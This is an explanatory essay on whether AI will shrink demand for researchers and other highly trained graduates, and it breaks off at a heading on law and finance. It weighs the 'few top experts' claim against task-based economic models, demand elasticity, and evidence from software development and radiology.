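# AI and the demand for highly trained graduates: how many researchers will society need?

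## The claim that a few top experts will be enough

Modern economies produce large numbers of highly trained graduates, such as researchers, lawyers, doctors, engineers and analysts, whose work takes a degree and then years of further study or practice to learn. In 2025 and 2026, as AI systems moved from answering exam questions to producing research, several scientists and commentators began to argue that society will soon want far fewer of them. They argue that most of these graduates spend their days applying known methods to familiar kinds of problem, which AI can do for less money. On this view, employers will keep paying only for the few whose work nobody else can match, and universities can stop training the rest.

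Some people make this claim about law and medicine too. Fore (2026), in *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste*, reported one former executive's view that these degrees take so long that AI will catch up before the student graduates. But the most detailed versions of the claim are about researchers, especially mathematicians, so it helps to know first how a research career works.

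### Research jobs and who pays for them

A research career normally begins with a PhD, a degree that a student earns by making an original contribution to a field under an established researcher's supervision. It takes about three to six years, depending on the country. Students in American science departments rarely pay for it. They get a stipend in return for working as teaching assistants, who teach undergraduates, or as research assistants, who work on a professor's project and are paid from its grant. Many ordinary employees who run experiments or prepare data, often with only a first degree, are also called research assistants. After the PhD, many people take a postdoc, a research job that lasts a few years and is funded by a senior scientist's grant or a personal fellowship.

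That senior scientist is the principal investigator, or PI. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) describes a division of labour in which the PI sets the direction and judges the results, and the others do the experiments, code, data collection and proofs. Typically a university pays the PI's salary and a government agency or charity pays for the team. Companies also employ researchers, on ordinary salaries, in the hope of profit. Becoming a PI takes a long time. A former official of the US National Institutes of Health, cited in The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*, puts the average age at a first major independent grant at 45. By the same account, American scientists spend roughly 45 per cent of their time on administration.

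Most of a grant goes to paying people. In *AI is to academic research what the tractor was to farming*, a post of 5 December 2026, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire describes how a professor usually proposes a programme, wins perhaps five years of funding and hires mostly graduate students to carry it out. Lemire (2026) dates this model to about the 1970s, when universities multiplied the number of graduate degrees. An unnamed professor at Dartmouth College estimated that one mathematics PhD costs the college at least $500,000 over five years, according to the Chinese news report *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (封面新闻, 2026), which adds that the basis of the figure needs explaining.

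### Why research moved from lone scholars to teams

At the beginning of the twentieth century a scientific paper had one or two authors, and many now have dozens. The economist Benjamin Jones explained this in 2009 by what he called the burden of knowledge. Every discovery adds to what a newcomer has to learn before making a new one. Newcomers can respond by studying for longer or by learning a narrower slice of the field, and Jones found signs of both in American patent records. Over time, inventors were older at their first invention and more specialised. Because a narrow specialist cannot finish a broad project alone, specialists work in teams, and the same records show these teams growing.

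On this account, a PI hires some people for knowledge the PI lacks and others for work the PI could do but has no time for. AI might weaken either reason, though how much it lightens the burden of knowledge is disputed. The blogger pracheeac argues in *Free the PhD* that an AI search can now find the edge of a field, and that what took two years of reading can go much faster. But the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola (2026), in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, expects that becoming an expert will still take about as many hours as it used to, because the human brain sets the pace. Teams of specialists lose much of their purpose if a PI can use knowledge without mastering it, but not if somebody on the team still has to understand each part.

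AI can already do a good deal of the work itself. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. In an open letter quoted by Luckhurst (2026) in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society say that the leading models went from roughly a strong student's level to solving open research questions in three months. In machine learning, Stuff reports that a system built by the Singapore startup Analemma wrote 166 complete papers in about 417 hours for around $1,100, or less than seven dollars a paper, though these figures don't measure the papers' quality. Mol (2026) points out in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* that AI is most capable in fields where even the hardest questions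 have answers that a machine can check. Programming and mathematics are the standard examples.

### Who makes the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that few people can write a research plan worth executing, and each of them can now direct as much AI as they can pay for. A professor used to write such a plan to get money to hire students, who would carry it out. Lemire argues that a professor with a good plan can now "use it as a very good prompt for the AI" and let the system execute it. Lemire therefore predicts more solo authors, and says that access to the best AI will matter far more than access to lots of well-paid students.

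*What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, an essay from Washington University in St. Louis, gives a more detailed forecast for one profession. It divides mathematicians into a small, well-funded group who choose problems and invent frameworks, a second group who teach and translate mathematics for others, and a middle tier of competent researchers who publish solid papers in a narrow subfield while teaching calculus to engineers. For the middle tier it predicts "Not extinction, but significant contraction." The reason is largely financial. Most departments justify their size by the courses they teach to other departments' students, so AI tutors could eliminate mathematicians' posts even if AI never affected their research. The essay expects this to take about 15 years, which is slower than the process Lemire has in mind.

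In *Researcher in the Age of AI*, Saeed Khosravirad (2026) of Nokia Bell Labs argues that the old unit of one senior and three juniors gives way to "One Architect + One Hundred Agents". The architect decides which problems matter and sets AI systems to work on them. He borrows the term "Extremistan" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for any field where a few extreme successes swamp everyone else. Suppose a field used to produce 1,000 papers, ten of them outstanding, and AI multiplies both numbers by ten. Now 100 outstanding papers compete for the same readers, so being excellent is no longer enough to get a paper read, and "the average researcher becomes invisible". As evidence that the trend is under way, he points to the most-cited one per cent of scientists, whose share of all citations rose from 14 to 21 per cent between 2000 and 2015. Those figures predate the AI he describes,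 and they measure citations, not jobs. A researcher whom hardly anyone cites may still be needed to teach.

The only version with any mathematics in it comes from Mark Daley, in Western University's *Research and the commodification of intelligence*, an essay of 2025. Daley treats a laboratory as a machine that turns human effort and AI into papers, citations and grants, and assumes that AI's research ability doubles every sixteen months while its price falls. Everything then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a laboratory swaps people for AI as AI becomes the better bargain. If σ is greater than 1, human effort relative to AI effort halves every

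16 / (σ − 1) months.

With σ at 2 that means every 16 months, and with σ at 1.5 every 32. At 1 or below there is no such decline. In the essay's scenario, oversight rules and physical tasks such as pipetting keep human work from falling below a certain floor. Paid research posts for graduate students shrink to the legal minimum, and doctoral programmes become a way to staff undergraduate teaching. But the formula concerns a ratio, so a laboratory whose budget grew fast enough could keep its people even as the ratio collapsed. The essay also offers no evidence that σ has any particular value. Daley calls it "a thought experiment, not a forecast or a prediction", so people who cite it as a forecast are misreading it.

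*The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary* (Saunders, 2026) relays an online commentator's argument that nobody can still promise a first-year doctoral student an original result, because machines will find it first. In a talk, the Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked whether it still makes sense to do a PhD, then a postdoc, then apply for a faculty job, if one thinks artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) is likely within three years. *如果AGI三年内到来，博士还值得读吗？* (DeepTech深科技, 2026) reports that the talk was widely discussed in China.

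### Three meanings of "need"

When people say that society will "need" fewer researchers, they may mean that employers will hire fewer, that fewer would be best for society, or that fewer people will want the job. Any one of these could easily be true without the others.

Hiring depends on budgets as well as on technology. In November 2026 Dartmouth paused admissions to its mathematics PhD for 2027–28, a programme that usually takes seven to nine students a year. The college's stated reason was a review of the department, although the pause also appears to fit the forecast. D'Agostino (2026), in *It Is a Small Math Program*, notes that the college was also trying to cut $50 million from its spending. An unnamed professor quoted by 封面新闻 mainly blamed falling federal support for theoretical research and a change in the college's priorities, and described AI as a further pressure. The 封面新闻 report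 also cites a survey of 55 American research universities in which doctoral admissions for autumn 2026 were 15 per cent below the previous year's, a fall that should not be attributed entirely to AI.

What would be best for society is a different question, because much of the benefit of research goes to people who never paid for it. According to the Washington University in St. Louis essay, topology was considered useless for most of the twentieth century, before physicists and data scientists came to rely on it. No employer could have captured that benefit. The essay distinguishes the career structure of mathematics (posts, grants, journals) from its function, and notes that AI could damage either without damaging the other. Those who defend the PhD usually have the function in mind. Chu (2026), in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, wants people who can still judge and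 correct what AI produces. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, expects that controlling AI will create more skilled jobs than there are people to fill them. But even work that ought to be done will create jobs only if someone pays for it.

The claim also assumes that enough people will want to join the profession and stay in it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous doctoral student writes that they are leaving academia after the degree because the profession is "morphing into something unrecognizable", not because of job security or AI's superior ability. One letter proves little, but Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, treats a survey of mathematics PhD students and postdocs about their plans to stay as the sign of a dying field. A profession could run short of recruits even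 while it was cutting posts.

### The five premises

The claim that a few top experts will be enough rests on five premises.

1. AI can do routine cognitive work, which means applying known methods to familiar kinds of problem, as in standard coding, data analysis or document review.
2. Employers hire most highly trained graduates mainly for such work.
3. Demand for the output will not grow enough to re-employ the people whom AI displaces.
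4. AI cannot replace the top tier, the small share of a profession whose work others cannot match by spending more time on it.
5. A society can train that top tier without a wide base of trainees.

The following sections test each premise in turn. Lemire, Khosravirad, Daley and the Washington University essay all supply parts of the argument, but none asserts all five premises, and in places they contradict one another.

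Even if AI can do routine work, a job that is partly routine won't necessarily disappear. Economists estimate an occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work current AI can do or speed up, but an occupation can have high exposure and lose no jobs. Estimating headcount from exposure requires two more quantities. The automated share, s, is the fraction of a job's or project's tasks that AI does instead of people. The relative AI cost, r, is what AI costs for a task divided by what a person costs for the same task. Stuff estimates that Analemma's $1,100 would pay a research assistant for a couple of weeks. If an assistant needed three months to write one comparable paper, r for that task would be about 0.001. But s could still be modest for the scientist in charge, who also teaches and does administrative work.

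When AI takes over tasks that people did, employers need fewer people for each project, which is the displacement effect. Each project also becomes cheaper, so buyers may want more projects and hire more people to run them, which is the scale effect. The balance depends heavily on the demand elasticity, ε, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Lemire and Khosravirad, two of the best-known sources for the claim, both qualify it on this point. Lemire allows that there may be more human researchers overall if demand for research grows. Khosravirad expects demand to explode, citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. An anecdote supports them. In *AI is already 10x-ing academic research*, part of a series that OpenAI funded, the Stanford political economist Andy Hall describes building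 a laboratory around AI agents and then hiring fellows from all over the world to work in it.

The claim requires AI to overtake the middle of a profession and then stop, which is an odd assumption. Its defenders usually appeal to research judgement, meaning the ability to choose good questions, design informative tests and tell sound results from unsound ones. According to the Washington University essay, this will be the last human advantage to disappear. Khosravirad expects it to disappear too, and calls the architect "a transitional fortress". The UCLA computer scientist Amit Sahai reports that the systems he has worked with are "already producing beautiful new ideas", but he concludes that more experts will be needed, as the title *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai 2026) indicates. If AI does overtake the top experts, society will need even fewer of them than the claim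 assumes.

AI may also leave people with the less prestigious work. Marginal Revolution's *The future of the scientist in a world with advanced AI* (2024) describes a possible future in which AI does the modelling and statistics while humans gather data, do the laboratory work and persuade companies to share their records. Tasks like these would then be the bottleneck, limiting the output of the whole process because AI does not speed them up. They would require many capable people, very few of whom would need to be geniuses.

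AI is very good at learning codified knowledge, which is written down in texts and procedures. Tacit knowledge, such as a feel for when an experiment has gone wrong, is hard to write down, and people gain it through practice and mentoring. Junior researchers have traditionally picked it up while doing the routine work that AI now does. Khosravirad warns that each PI saves money by doing without a slow junior, but together they leave the next generation without architects. Selection is also a problem, because nobody knows at the outset which students will turn out to be exceptional. Lemire (2026) writes in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good mathematics thesis in a few weeks. If that is right, a thesis no longer shows who the best students are, and a society that wants to train only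 a few would need another way to pick them.

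## How automating part of a job changes the number of people hired

Most jobs for highly trained graduates involve several tasks. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* gives the example of a radiologist, who reads scans but also consults with patients, coordinates with other doctors, manages staff and keeps up with medical research. An AI that read every scan perfectly would still leave the other tasks to a person. Economists therefore treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask how hiring changes when machines take over some of them.

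*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the best-known version of this task model. The displacement effect lowers employment, while the scale effect raises it. The economy also keeps producing new tasks that people do better than machines, which creates more jobs, but the gains don't necessarily match the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to American industries and attributed three decades of slow employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, combined with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

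### A formula for headcount

A simple formula captures the displacement and scale effects. Suppose that a piece of work, such as a legal brief or a data analysis, costs 1 when people do all of it. AI then takes over a share s of the tasks (counting each task by what it used to cost) and does them for r times the human cost. People still do the remaining 1 − s. The new cost of the work is

c = (1 − s) + s·r = 1 − s(1 − r).

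If competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to buyers, the price falls from 1 to c. With a demand elasticity of ε, the quantity that buyers want then rises from 1 to c^(−ε). Each unit takes only 1 − s as much human work as it used to, so employment, as a multiple of its old level, is

L = (1 − s) · c^(−ε).

The first factor is the displacement effect and the second is the scale effect. The table gives results for r = 0.1, meaning AI does a task for a tenth of what a person would cost.

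| Automated share (s) | Unit cost (c) | L if ε = 0.5 | L if ε = 1 | L if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.109 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.84 |

In the middle column of results, ε is 1, which means buyers spend the same total amount whatever the price. With half the tasks automated, the product costs 0.55, of which 0.5 pays for human work, so people still receive 91 per cent of the money. The remaining 9 per cent pays for AI to do the other half of the work.

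The slope of L at s = 0 is ε(1 − r) − 1, so the first bit of automation creates jobs if ε exceeds 1/(1 − r), or about 1.11 in the table, and destroys them if ε is lower. The threshold is a little above 1 because automating one per cent of the work removes one per cent of the human tasks but cuts the price by slightly less, since the AI isn't free. For the machine-written papers from Analemma, with an r of about 0.001, the threshold is practically 1. If AI cost half as much as a person, the threshold would be 2. For a given automated share, expensive AI is worse for employment than cheap AI because it displaces just as many people but attracts fewer new buyers.

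At the other extreme, employment goes to zero as s approaches 1, no matter how elastic demand is. The price can't fall below r, so sales level off at r^(−ε) while the human share of each unit keeps shrinking. With ε at 2, employment rises until AI does about 89 per cent of the work, when it peaks at 2.8 times its original level. It returns to the original level at about 98.8 per cent. A profession could grow through nearly all of its automation and then collapse, so strong hiring today is only weak evidence that hiring will stay strong.

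The formula also shows how much of the work AI would have to do before a small top tier of people was enough. To shrink a profession to a tenth of its size, AI has to do 90 per cent of the work if buyers want no more of it at the lower price, about 96 per cent if ε is 0.5, about 99 per cent if ε is 1, and 99.9 per cent if ε is 2. People who expect most graduates to become superfluous are therefore making a strong assumption either about demand or about how little work will be left for humans.

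Exposure estimates can't settle how automation will change hiring. The most cited ones come from a 2023 paper, "GPTs are GPTs". As Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the paper found that about 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and that about 19 per cent could have half or more affected. The occupations of workers in the second group would lose half their jobs only if AI took over every affected task and ε were zero. The first condition is doubtful, because a task counts as exposed even if AI merely helps a person do it faster. The magazine The Argument notes that such measures mostly concern what AI could do, rather than how people use it at work.

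### The Jevons paradox

Optimists about graduate jobs usually appeal to the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that because efficient engines made steam power cheaper, people would find more uses for it and burn more coal in total. By the same argument, if AI lets lawyers and programmers do more work per hour, the world may use more hours of their time. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, applies this to law and concludes that because AI makes legal services cheaper, it will expand legal work and create new kinds of it.

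In *The Dark Side of the Jevons Paradox*, Newport describes the fear that the Jevons argument is meant to answer, which is that companies will fire 80 per cent of their programmers if one can do the work of five. In the formula, this happens when s = 0.8 and ε = 0. With the same s and r = 0.1, companies would keep about 71 per cent of their programmers if ε = 1, and employ two and a half times as many as before if ε = 2. The Jevons paradox is a name for one range of values of ε, so using the name doesn't show that ε is in that range.

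Even if the world wants five times as many contracts, programs or papers, it may not need more people to produce them. When AI does 90 per cent of the work and ε is 1, output grows more than fivefold while employment falls by nearly half.

Employment in an industry can rise or fall as its work is automated. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that the output of an American cotton worker rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Productivity kept rising in the twentieth century, but demand no longer kept up. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in broadwoven textiles and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in primary steel. Trade accounts for some of these losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but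 Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand.

Bessen's explanation is that demand becomes less elastic as a product gets cheaper. People value some uses of cloth more than others. When cloth is expensive, they buy it only for the most valuable uses, such as a first set of clothes, and a price cut leads them to buy it for many others. Once cloth is so cheap that people already have their shirts, sheets and curtains, a further price cut adds very few uses.

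This matters for the table, which holds ε constant. Suppose the values of all possible uses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a price p, buyers pay for the fraction 1 − p of these uses, and the elasticity is p/(1 − p), which is above 1 only while the price is above one half. Start at a price of 0.8, where buyers pay for a fifth of the possible uses and ε is 4. If AI takes over half the work at r = 0.1, the price falls to 0.44, sales rise 2.8 times and employment rises to 1.4 times its old level. If AI takes over 90 per cent, the price falls to about 0.15 and sales rise 4.2 times, but employment falls to 0.42 times its old level. Sales can't rise much further, because most of the uses now have a buyer. With a constant elasticity of 4, employment would have risen 77-fold. High elasticity at today's prices is therefore a poor guide to what happens after the very large price cut that proponents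 of the few-experts claim expect.

Whether AI leads a profession to hire more or fewer people depends largely on how much unmet demand there is for its work. A profession whose prices now keep most potential clients away has much more room to grow than one that already serves nearly everybody who could use it. Fortune (2026) raises the possibility that most of the demand for legal memos, financial models and consulting presentations was already being met, in which case firms would use AI to do the same work with fewer people. It also notes that cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and that accounting software destroyed bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew. In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), Bessen expects today's technologies to shrink some industries and expand others, with painful moves between them, which seems a reasonable guess for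 the professions too.

### Why it matters which tasks disappear

The headcount formula assumes that tasks differ only in cost. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that this misses something important. They compare two American occupations that involved a lot of routine record-keeping in 1980, before computers transformed both.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Change in employment | Change in real hourly pay |
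|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | −13% |

Computers took over the simpler part of an accounting clerk's job, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult reconciliations and problem-solving. Someone who was good only at the simple part could no longer do the job. For inventory clerks, scanners and software took over the hardest part, tracking stock and calculating prices. The remaining work was mostly counting and shelving, which almost anybody can do, so many more people could enter the occupation and pay fell.

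This result follows from two assumptions. The first is that a worker can do every task up to a certain level of difficulty and none above it. The second is that each worker must be able to do every task in the job that machines can't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the job. Automating easy tasks makes the remaining work more demanding on average, while automating the hardest ones opens the job to people who couldn't do it before.

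To test the theory, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018, and measured the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words describing it were. They then compared these changes with changes in pay and employment between 1980 and 2018. With the number of tasks held constant, a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in an occupation's required expertise went with nearly 2 per cent higher pay and about 5 per cent fewer jobs over a decade, relative to other occupations. A 10 per cent increase in the number of tasks went with about 14 per cent more jobs when expertise was held constant.

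The vocabulary measure gives executives low scores because their tasks have vague descriptions, like "prepare plans". It would probably underrate research judgement in the same way, because choosing a good question is hard but can be described in simple words.

The fall in employment among accounting clerks also has more than one possible explanation. Autor and Thompson think it happened because too few people could meet the higher standard. Their model assumes elastic demand, and they acknowledge that employers may instead have had all the accounting they wanted. The rise in pay fits their explanation, since employers usually pay more for scarce skills. But average pay also rises when the worst-paid clerks leave, and the data aren't precise enough to separate the two causes reliably. The explanation matters a great deal for training, because training more people would put more of them in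 work if qualified people are scarce, but would only increase competition for the same jobs if demand is exhausted.

### Which clerks graduates resemble

Until recently, graduate professions were more like the accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson observe that the routine tasks in professional and technical jobs were often supporting activities, such as data entry, filing and standard reports. Computers took over these tasks and left professionals with the difficult ones. If AI does the same, the professions should become smaller and better paid, which is close to the few-experts claim.

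But AI can also automate the difficult part of a job. Programmers of older software had to write down every rule, which protected work that depended on tacit knowledge. AI systems learn from examples, so they can pick up rules that nobody has managed to state. If AI takes over diagnosis, one of a doctor's most expert tasks, the expertise theory predicts lower pay for doctors and more work for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, if the law allows them to do it. Autor and Thompson expect medical guilds to resist. Lemire describes the same situation in research, remarking that a person without advanced mathematics can now produce the equivalent of a good thesis. The barrier to entry falls, and the occupation becomes more like that of the inventory clerks.

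A tool that automates standard coding can have opposite effects on senior and junior software engineers. Writing standard code takes seniors' time away from design, but it is the main skill juniors offer employers. Autor and Thompson therefore predict higher pay for seniors and lower pay for juniors. They think junior employment may still grow as people with shallower technical skills enter the field.

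This is a problem for the few-experts claim. One would expect a small, highly paid elite only if AI takes over the easy tasks and then remains unable to do the hard ones for a long time. As AI gets better at the hard tasks, the theory increasingly points to a larger and worse-paid profession, at least while people still have something to do and buyers want much more of the product. After that, the formula's other result applies, and employment falls towards zero for experts and novices alike.

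### What the formula leaves out

The headcount formula holds pay fixed, but people may accept less money to keep working. With half the tasks automated, r = 0.1 and ε = 1, employment falls to 0.91 at fixed pay. If pay drops by a fifth, the unit cost falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and employment rises to 1.11. Stable employment can therefore hide a serious loss of demand. This is especially likely in professions with long training, because people who have spent ten years qualifying will probably take a pay cut before they leave.

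*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) models the whole American labour market, allowing pay to adjust and workers to change occupation. In the model, AI can automate tasks, speed them up, or simplify them so that less skilled people can do them. In the scenario with moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent, mostly because AI automates tasks and speeds them up. The ratio between high and low earners' wages falls by 24 per cent, mainly because of simplification. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls the most, as with the inventory clerks. Engineering and architecture degrees gain value, while law, political science and philosophy degrees lose it. These results are simulated and rely on language models' estimates of what AI can do to each task, so the ranking of degrees is less reliable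 than the mechanism.

The formula also leaves out new tasks. According to Autor and Thompson, about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* adds that people in new kinds of work earn a premium because few others have the necessary expertise. That is encouraging for people who can retrain, but the new work often goes to someone else. For example, Autor and Thompson write that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

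Checking AI output is a less helpful kind of new task, because it raises the cost of the existing product. Suppose that checking takes a tenth as much human work as the whole job used to. If half the original tasks are automated and ε is 0.5, checking raises employment from 0.67 to 0.74. If ε is 2, checking lowers employment from 1.65 to 1.42, because the higher price eliminates more work than the checking creates. Checking could still be worth its cost if buyers would refuse unchecked work.

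AI can also raise output without taking over any task. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, model AI only as a tool that helps people work. If such a tool multiplies everyone's productivity by a at no extra cost, the price falls to 1/a of its original level and employment is multiplied by a^(ε − 1). Employment rises whenever ε is above 1, and there is no final collapse, because people always remain part of the process. In their models, thinly staffed tasks can become bottlenecks that limit productivity across the whole economy. A profession where AI remains a tool could therefore have a very different future from one where AI becomes a substitute, even if both are equally exposed today.

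Finally, s is the share of work that employers have handed over to AI, which can be far below the share AI is able to do. Iscenko and Millet (2026) cite Census data in which only 12 per cent of large American businesses were using AI in the third quarter of 2025. That figure is more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since. But when Althoff and Reichardt added adoption costs to the moderate scenario, using data on who currently adopts AI, the average wage gain shrank from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Slow adoption delays both effects on hiring, but the fall in hiring may come first, because an employer can stop recruiting as soon as it expects to need fewer people, whereas new customers appear only after prices have fallen.

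## What has happened to jobs and pay in the professions

The headcount formula allows for either a hiring boom or a collapse. By late 2026, enough professionals were using AI for economists to start checking which was happening. New graduates have fared worse than experienced workers, but experienced workers make up most of any profession, so its size depends mainly on them.

### Software developers

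AI has changed programming more than any other professional job. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can check before merging it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

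AI did not cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter versions of the method put the gain at 14 to 18 per cent, with margins of error that include zero. He and colleagues think these versions understate a gain that grows with use. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this difference may be partly because productive people use AI more.

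The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the engineers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Nobody measured what the added code was worth. The gains were broadly similar from ordinary engineers up to the most senior ones, so there is no sign here that AI mainly raises the output of the best people, although job titles are a crude measure of ability.

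The company did not halve its engineering staff when the number of pull requests per developer roughly doubled. Its total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, which implies that about one and a half times as many people were submitting code. Some of them may have been managers who had rarely programmed before, and a company with expanding products would probably have hired anyway. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool, about 7 per cent of what an average American developer earns.

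Developers can write more code without producing more software that people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

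| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

How companies measure output matters a great deal for jobs. If buyers wanted a fixed amount of software, a company that counted commits would conclude that it could do without 64 per cent of its developers, while one that counted releases would conclude that it could do without 23 per cent.

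Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks, since people still have to review code, decide what belongs in a product and launch it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which makes more of one a very poor replacement for the other. To see how poor, suppose that output Y depends equally on code, X, and human review, H, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25 the standard formula is

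Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Without more reviewing, even an infinite amount of code raises it by only 26 per cent, so a company that wants more has to hire reviewers or automate the review. Daley's scenario for research needs an elasticity above 1, so the software estimate is some evidence against it, though laboratories may differ from software companies.

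Customer demand may be a bottleneck too. In the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, developers have launched more new apps since mid-2025, with sharp increases in the Apple and Chrome stores and little change on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need time to discover them. These figures exclude software that companies write for their own use or sell to other companies, which is a large part of what professional developers produce.

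Employment has held up so far. According to Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, developers were a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, and their average pay was slightly up at about $148,000. More recent data from the job site Indeed, cited in Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), show that American listings for developers rose almost 15 per cent from late February 2025, while listings for all jobs fell 7 per cent. Developer listings were still about 27.5 per cent below their level before the pandemic, after companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and then cut back. Senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the growth in the year to May 2026. Demand for experienced developers therefore seems to have risen since early 2025, although not every advertisement leads to a hire.

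Industry totals look worse. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) uses official payroll data up to November to show that the American information sector lost 109,000 jobs in a year, or nearly 4 per cent, and is back to its 2015 size. But this sector also includes film, broadcasting and telecommunications. The statistics classify people by their workplace's main activity, and Wolf Street notes that many former information workers now do similar work at workplaces counted in other industries.

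### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Inside Story, he thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten, and said there were already plenty of them.

The technology did improve quickly. By 2017 some AI models beat radiologists on some benchmarks, as Garicano notes in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025). Yet American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Radiologists' average pay that year was $571,000, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites Indeed data showing more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier. It also cites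 an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, against 3 per cent for all occupations.

Some of the evidence people cite for this boom concerns a different job. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians, who operate the scanners. Radiologists are the doctors who interpret the images. The shortage suggests that hospitals want to do more scans, but it could exist even if AI read every image.

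The evidence on whether each radiologist now reads more scans is less clear than the evidence on posts and pay. Population ageing and rising cancer rates have pushed demand for imaging beyond what the American workforce can handle, according to Issue Number One (2026). AI does not always help with the backlog. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because they have to check which detections are real. But a more recent Swedish study of mammography, published in 2026 and mentioned in Smithsonian Magazine, indicates that AI could improve testing and ease doctors' workloads.

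The failure of Hinton's forecast is weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox than it looks, because demand for scans rose mainly as the number of old and ill people grew, not because prices fell. Patients with insurance rarely pay the full price anyway. Radiologists' high pay also reflects their limited supply, since they need years of training and the number of training places is fixed. AI hasn't yet made radiology cheap, so nobody knows how many radiologists hospitals would employ if it did.

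The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton's remarks in person, separates the prediction that AI would read scans well from the advice to stop training radiologists. Gans found the prediction compelling, but the advice didn't follow from it. The advice also depended on reading scans being most of the job, hospitals letting AI do it alone and demand staying the same. If training programmes had taken the advice, the present shortage would be worse.

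### Law, finance and consulting

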